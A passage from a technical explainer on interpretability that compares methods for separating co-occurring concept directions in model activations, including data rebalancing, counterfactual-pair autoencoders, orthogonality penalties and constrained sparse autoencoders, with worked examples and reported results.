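For the running pair, with a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the mean difference for concept 1 is a₁ + 0.8a₂. Suppose we instead use equal numbers of inputs with neither concept, only concept 1, only concept 2, and both. The average activation is then (1.3, 0.4) with concept 1 and (0.3, 0.4) without it, so the difference is (1, 0), which is a₁. The 0.8a₂ term disappears because concept 2 is now equally common in inputs with and without concept 1.

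The companions contribute nothing to the mean difference as long as each one is equally common with and without the target. For 20 companions, that means meeting 20 conditions, so the data doesn't need to include all of the about two million combinations of the 21 concepts.

Rebalancing the data requires labels for every concept that co-occurs with the target, and enough inputs where only one of the two is present. A balanced dataset has equal numbers of inputs with both concepts, only the target, only the other concept, and neither. If the concepts are both present or both absent in 90% of the original inputs, the balanced dataset can include at most 20% of those inputs. At 99%, it can include at most 2%. If neither concept ever appears without the other, rebalancing is impossible.

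Rebalancing the data changes the estimate but not the model, so any side effects from overlapping directions remain. The trade-off between erasing one concept and preserving the other also remains. On the balanced data, LEACE would remove concept 1 and leave concept 2 intact, because the two are uncorrelated there. But on ordinary text, concept 1 could still be predicted from concept 2.

Datasets with different mixtures can help even without labels for the companion. Venkatesh and Kurapath point to theorems that use varied datasets this way in causal representation learning, the study of how to recover the causes behind data. Suppose the running pair agrees on 90% of inputs in one dataset and 60% in another, and the datasets are otherwise the same. The mean differences for concept 1 are then a₁ + 0.8a₂ and a₁ + 0.2a₂. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.6a₂, so we learn the direction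 of concept 2 without labelling it. We still know a₁ only up to an added multiple of a₂, because we don't know the weights 0.8 and 0.2.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Independence alone doesn't make concepts identifiable. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can recover the underlying factors of arbitrary data without assumptions about both the model and the data, even when those factors are independent.

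Different sets of independent factors can produce the same data. For two independent strengths with continuous distributions, we can stretch each one until it follows a standard Gaussian distribution, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and undo the stretching. The new strengths are also independent and have the same distributions as the old ones, but each depends on both originals. For any network that generates data from the old strengths, another network generates exactly the same data from the new ones. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that a representation that separates one set of factors must therefore mix the other.

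This doesn't contradict the identification theorems for dictionaries, because they assume that activations are sums of directions and that few concepts are active. The stretching and rotating generally break both assumptions. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) likewise says that the theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, since real data may have structure that a method can use. But success then depends partly on assumptions that the data alone can't confirm.

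### Pairs of inputs that differ in a few concepts

A counterfactual pair is two inputs that differ in some concepts and share the rest. Subtracting their activations cancels everything they share. If a pair differs only in concept 1, the difference points along a₁, however strongly concept 1 correlates with other concepts in ordinary text.

The pairs can differ in several unknown concepts. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, give the example of changing "pretty pink round matte frame" to "ugly grey round metallic frame", which alters three properties and preserves two. Their autoencoder reconstructs the difference between the activations using as few changes as possible. They prove that it finds the directions of all the concepts that vary within pairs, up to order and length, under these conditions:

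- Activations are a linear function of the concept strengths.
- The directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent, so there can be at most n of them.
- For any two varying concepts, some pairs change the first but not the second, and others do the reverse.
- When a set of concepts changes, the sizes of the changes vary continuously, and together the changes cover every dimension of the space of varying concepts.
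- The autoencoder has one latent per varying concept, reconstructs as accurately as possible, and uses no more changes on average than the true concepts do.

The second condition avoids the limit that N concepts cannot all be separated linearly in n dimensions. Concepts that stay fixed within every pair cancel out, so only the varying ones have to fit within the n dimensions.

Pairs can also separate a parent concept from its child. If Paris never appears without France, unpaired activations determine the direction of Paris only up to adding a multiple of the direction of France. But if two otherwise matching texts both mention France and only one mentions Paris, the difference between their activations can give the direction of Paris. This assumes that France is equally strong in both activations. If the network strengthens France when Paris appears, the difference also includes some of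 France's direction.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the final layer of Gemma 2 2B. They scored each method by how closely its latents correlated with the labelled concepts, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Data | Paired method | Gemma Scope SAE | Linear probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
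| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The large gain came from data in which each pair changed only one of the two correlated concepts, so every pair separated them. On the other three datasets, the gains over the SAE were small and labelled probes did better, by a wide margin for sycophancy and refusal.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that two prompts drawn at random can also serve as a pair. Such pairs are easy to collect, but almost every concept then varies in some pair, so there are probably more than n varying concepts, in which case the theorem no longer applies. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover concepts that are either present or absent, because their changes can only be 1 or −1.

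### Forcing labelled directions apart

If every concept has labels, another option is to push the estimated directions apart. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) does this for image models. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, beards and neckties often appear together because both are common in pictures of men. Their vectors therefore point in similar directions.

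Their starting vector for each concept comes from a least-squares fit that predicts activations from the concept's label, which gives the same direction as the mean difference. They then adjust all the vectors together to minimise

fit error + α · (sum of squared entries of CCᵀ − I)

where the rows of C are the concept vectors, I is the identity matrix and α sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is zero when all the vectors are perpendicular and have length 1.

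On CelebA and on artificial bird pictures, the vectors became almost perpendicular within 300 rounds of training. On average, they still ranked images with a concept above images without it nearly as well as before, though the ranking improved for some concepts and got worse for others. When α was very large, the ranking got much worse. Erogullari and colleagues expect that such a penalty mostly produces random perpendicular directions.

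In the running example, whether this method finds the true directions depends on the angle between them. Suppose training rotates both vectors by equal angles until they are perpendicular. If the true directions are perpendicular, the mean differences are (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), and rotating them apart gives exactly (1, 0) and (0, 1). But if the true cosine is 0.6, the first vector ends up at about (0.95, −0.32), which is proportional to a₁ − 0.33a₂, so the rotation has replaced an unwanted positive contribution from concept 2 with a negative one.

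Equal rotation can also fail when the true directions are perpendicular but one concept is much more common. In the earlier example, where France is more common than Paris, the vector for Paris contains 0.96 of France's direction. Equal rotation reduces this to 0.29, but it also changes the amount of Paris in France's vector from 0.2 to −0.29, which is slightly worse.

Forcing the vectors apart removes an error that depends on co-occurrence, but it relies on an assumption about the model's geometry. The adjusted vector can still be more useful than the mean difference. When Erogullari and colleagues added the original necktie vector inside an image generator, the faces also gained moustaches and glasses. The adjusted vector added the necktie with much less effect on other features. This evidence comes from a few example pictures, not a measured rate.

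A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. A timestamp was added to 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so a classifier learned to treat the timestamp as a sign of blond hair. A white box was also added to half of the pictures with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Removing the original timestamp vector from the activations helped only slightly on pictures with timestamps and greatly reduced accuracy on clean ones. Removing the adjusted vector worked well on both. Part of the damage from removing the original vector probably came from losing information about hair colour, because a mean difference for timestamps also contains some of the direction for blond hair.

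We can also fit the activations to all 40 of the same labels at once, without assuming that the concept directions are perpendicular. Each resulting vector describes the effect of one concept with the others held fixed. For the running pair, this returns a₁ and a₂ exactly, whatever their cosine. Like rebalancing, this method needs some inputs where the concepts differ, and it can't correct for co-occurring concepts that nobody has labelled.

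### Sparse autoencoders built to agree

Without labels, researchers can at least redesign an SAE to try to get the same result every time. Nelson and colleagues make three changes to a TopK SAE. They let latents take negative values, so one latent can cover two opposite directions. They also penalize overlap between latents that compete to represent the same input, and replace the one-step encoder with one that updates the latent values over five steps.

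The penalty takes the 2k latents with the largest readings on an input and adds up each one's squared overlaps with the rest, so it targets the overlaps most likely to cause confusion. Under conditions on the variety of supports and strengths, two SAEs with low reconstruction error and low overlap of this kind provably have nearly the same directions and activate nearly the same latents. A check with the proof assistant Lean showed that the original condition on the strengths was too weak, and the proof now uses a different one.

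With all three changes, two training runs used almost the same latents on artificial data with 4,096 randomly directed concepts in 768 dimensions. Of the latents active in at least one run, the share active in both rose from 11% to 99.7%. But the active concepts were chosen at random, so the test didn't include co-occurrence. The concepts' strengths were also negative half the time, which put the ordinary TopK SAE at a disadvantage.

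The results on the language model Pythia-160M were mixed. The table shows them as the three changes are added one at a time. The last column shows how well switching off latents removed a misleading correlation from a classifier.

| SAE | Squared overlaps per latent | Active latents shared between runs | Correlation removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.183 | 40% | 0.381 |
| with negative values | 0.183 | 63% | 0.330 |
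| with the overlap penalty too | 0.114 | 53% | 0.348 |
| with the five-step encoder too | 0.132 | 38% | 0.293 |

For random directions, the first column would be about 79/768 = 0.10, so the penalty removed most of the excess overlap. But the runs didn't agree more, and the ordinary SAE remained the best at removing the correlation. Even runs that agreed perfectly could share an error, and Nelson and colleagues say their condition doesn't guarantee recovery of the true concepts. If the model stores co-occurring concepts in overlapping directions, a penalty on that overlap pushes the SAE away from those directions.

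*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) restricts the dictionary more severely. Each latent's direction may have nonzero entries in only d of the n coordinates, which the method picks at random before training. Two latents that have no coordinates in common are perpendicular.

The theorem requires every group of s latents, for s up to 2k, to use at least (1 − ε)ds different coordinates between them. It also defines β as √d times the largest entry of any direction, which is 1 when each direction's nonzero entries all have the same size. If

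2β²ε < 1

then no two lists of at most k active latents give the same x. A stricter condition ensures that orthogonal matching pursuit finds the right list.

The experiments mostly fall outside this guarantee. With 512 dimensions, k = 64 and d = 7, a group of 128 latents has 896 nonzero entries. Even if β is 1, the theorem requires those entries to cover more than 448 coordinates, but a typical random group covers only about 424. With d = 50, a group would have to cover more than 3,200 coordinates, but there are only 512. Mendoza-Smith presents the theorems as a reason for the design and doesn't claim that they guarantee the behavior of the trained SAEs.

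The main practical gain is a smaller decoder. On Qwen2.5-3B, the version with d = 7 had 293 times fewer learned decoder values than an ordinary SAE and preserved the model's predictions 84% as well. On Pythia-70M, language-model judges rated the coherence of its latents at 2.8 out of 5 with d = 7 and 3.7 with d = 200, compared with 3.6 for an ordinary SAE.

The restriction limits how well the dictionary can match the model. If a concept's direction is spread evenly over 512 coordinates, a latent with seven nonzero entries can have a cosine similarity with it of at most √(7/512) ≈ 0.12. With 200 nonzero entries, the maximum is 0.63. The SAE can combine several latents to reconstruct such a concept, but no single latent will isolate it.

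### Retraining the model around the dictionary

Changing the model to fit the dictionary removes the mismatch. Miller and colleagues do this, starting from a bound on an intervention's error.

In their setup, the correct output depends on the concept strengths z, but the model reads each strength by taking the inner product of x with that concept's own direction. Raising concept j by δ therefore produces reading errors of

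(AᵀA − I)(z + δeⱼ)

where eⱼ is the list with a 1 for concept j and 0 for all others. The output probabilities come from a linear map of the readings followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. If s is the largest factor by which the linear map can stretch a list of readings, the output error is at most s/2 times the length of the list of reading errors. Squaring this, separating the error that was already there from the error the intervention adds, and averaging over all concepts gives

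average squared output error ≤ ½s²(E + δ²T)

Here E is the average squared length of the reading errors before the intervention. T is the sum of a direction's squared overlaps with all the others, averaged over directions. If k randomly chosen concepts are active and their strengths have mean zero and variance σ², then E equals kσ²T, so the whole bound is proportional to T.

No penalty can reduce T below N/n − 1, which is 27.4 for the N = 65,536 latents and n = 2,304 dimensions in the experiment. The result is only an upper bound, so a large T doesn't prove that an intervention will fail.

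The step that makes everything proportional to T excludes co-occurrence. Suppose ten relatives of a concept are active at strength 1 and each overlaps with it by 0.5. If the signs of their strengths are random and independent, the average squared error in the concept's reading is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If all the strengths are positive, as they would be for relatives that are present, the error is 10 × 0.5 = 5, so the squared error is 25. Two dictionaries with the same T can therefore produce very different amounts of interference on real text.

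Miller and colleagues used the versions of Gemma 2 2B mentioned earlier, which they had retrained on mathematical word problems around an SAE with fixed directions. The SAE has 20 active latents per activation and sits after layer 13 of 26, so all information has to pass through it. They compared four weights for the penalty on squared overlaps, from 0 to 10⁻⁴. To save computation, they applied the penalty to only 1,024 randomly chosen latents at each training step.

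The isolation test used 12 latents for men's first names. Each name was written into 30 problems. Whenever the name's latent fired, it was switched off and the latent for one of the other 11 names was activated, for a total of 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 tests. The old name almost always disappeared from the answer. The new name appeared in 62.2% of answers without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty. Between 60% and 66% of solutions were correct in every setting.

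The other measures improved less. The share of the original answer's wording that survived the swap in order rose from 0.763 without the penalty to 0.773 with the strongest one, and the shift in which latents were active fell from 0.222 to 0.214. At the two intermediate penalties, both measures were worse than with no penalty even though the overlap was lower, so reducing overlap didn't consistently reduce interference.

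Smaller tests gave similar results. When Miller and colleagues swapped animals, the share of correct solutions rose from 62.8% to 72.5%, and the share of answers containing the new animal rose from 90.6% to 93.4%. In Llama 3.2 1B, stronger penalties also made the new name appear more often, and the two strongest removed the old name more reliably.

These tests provide little evidence about co-occurring concepts, because the names in a word problem are mostly alternatives to one another and the solution doesn't depend on which name is used. A test of isolation under co-occurrence would change one concept and check whether the concept that usually appears with it also changes.

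With the strongest penalty, the SAE used only about two thirds as many latents as it did without one. Part of the reduction in overlap may therefore come from representing fewer concepts, which would lower the minimum overlap.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe this approach as a potential way forward and say that it gives activations a unique representation. The measurements don't establish uniqueness. For 20 active latents, the coherence condition requires every overlap to be below 1/39, or 0.0256. The Welch bound for this dictionary is 0.0205, so the largest overlap would have to be within 25% of the theoretical minimum. Miller and colleagues report the total overlap in samples of latents, not the largest single overlap. Some weaker condition might still guarantee uniqueness, but they haven't shown that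 their dictionary meets one.

Even a perfect result in the adapted model wouldn't show whether an edit to the original would be equally clean. The method is therefore better suited to someone who can deploy the adapted model than to someone who needs to inspect an existing one. Barez and colleagues suggest that methods trained with labels may be more reliable than SAEs for finding a specific concept in an existing model.
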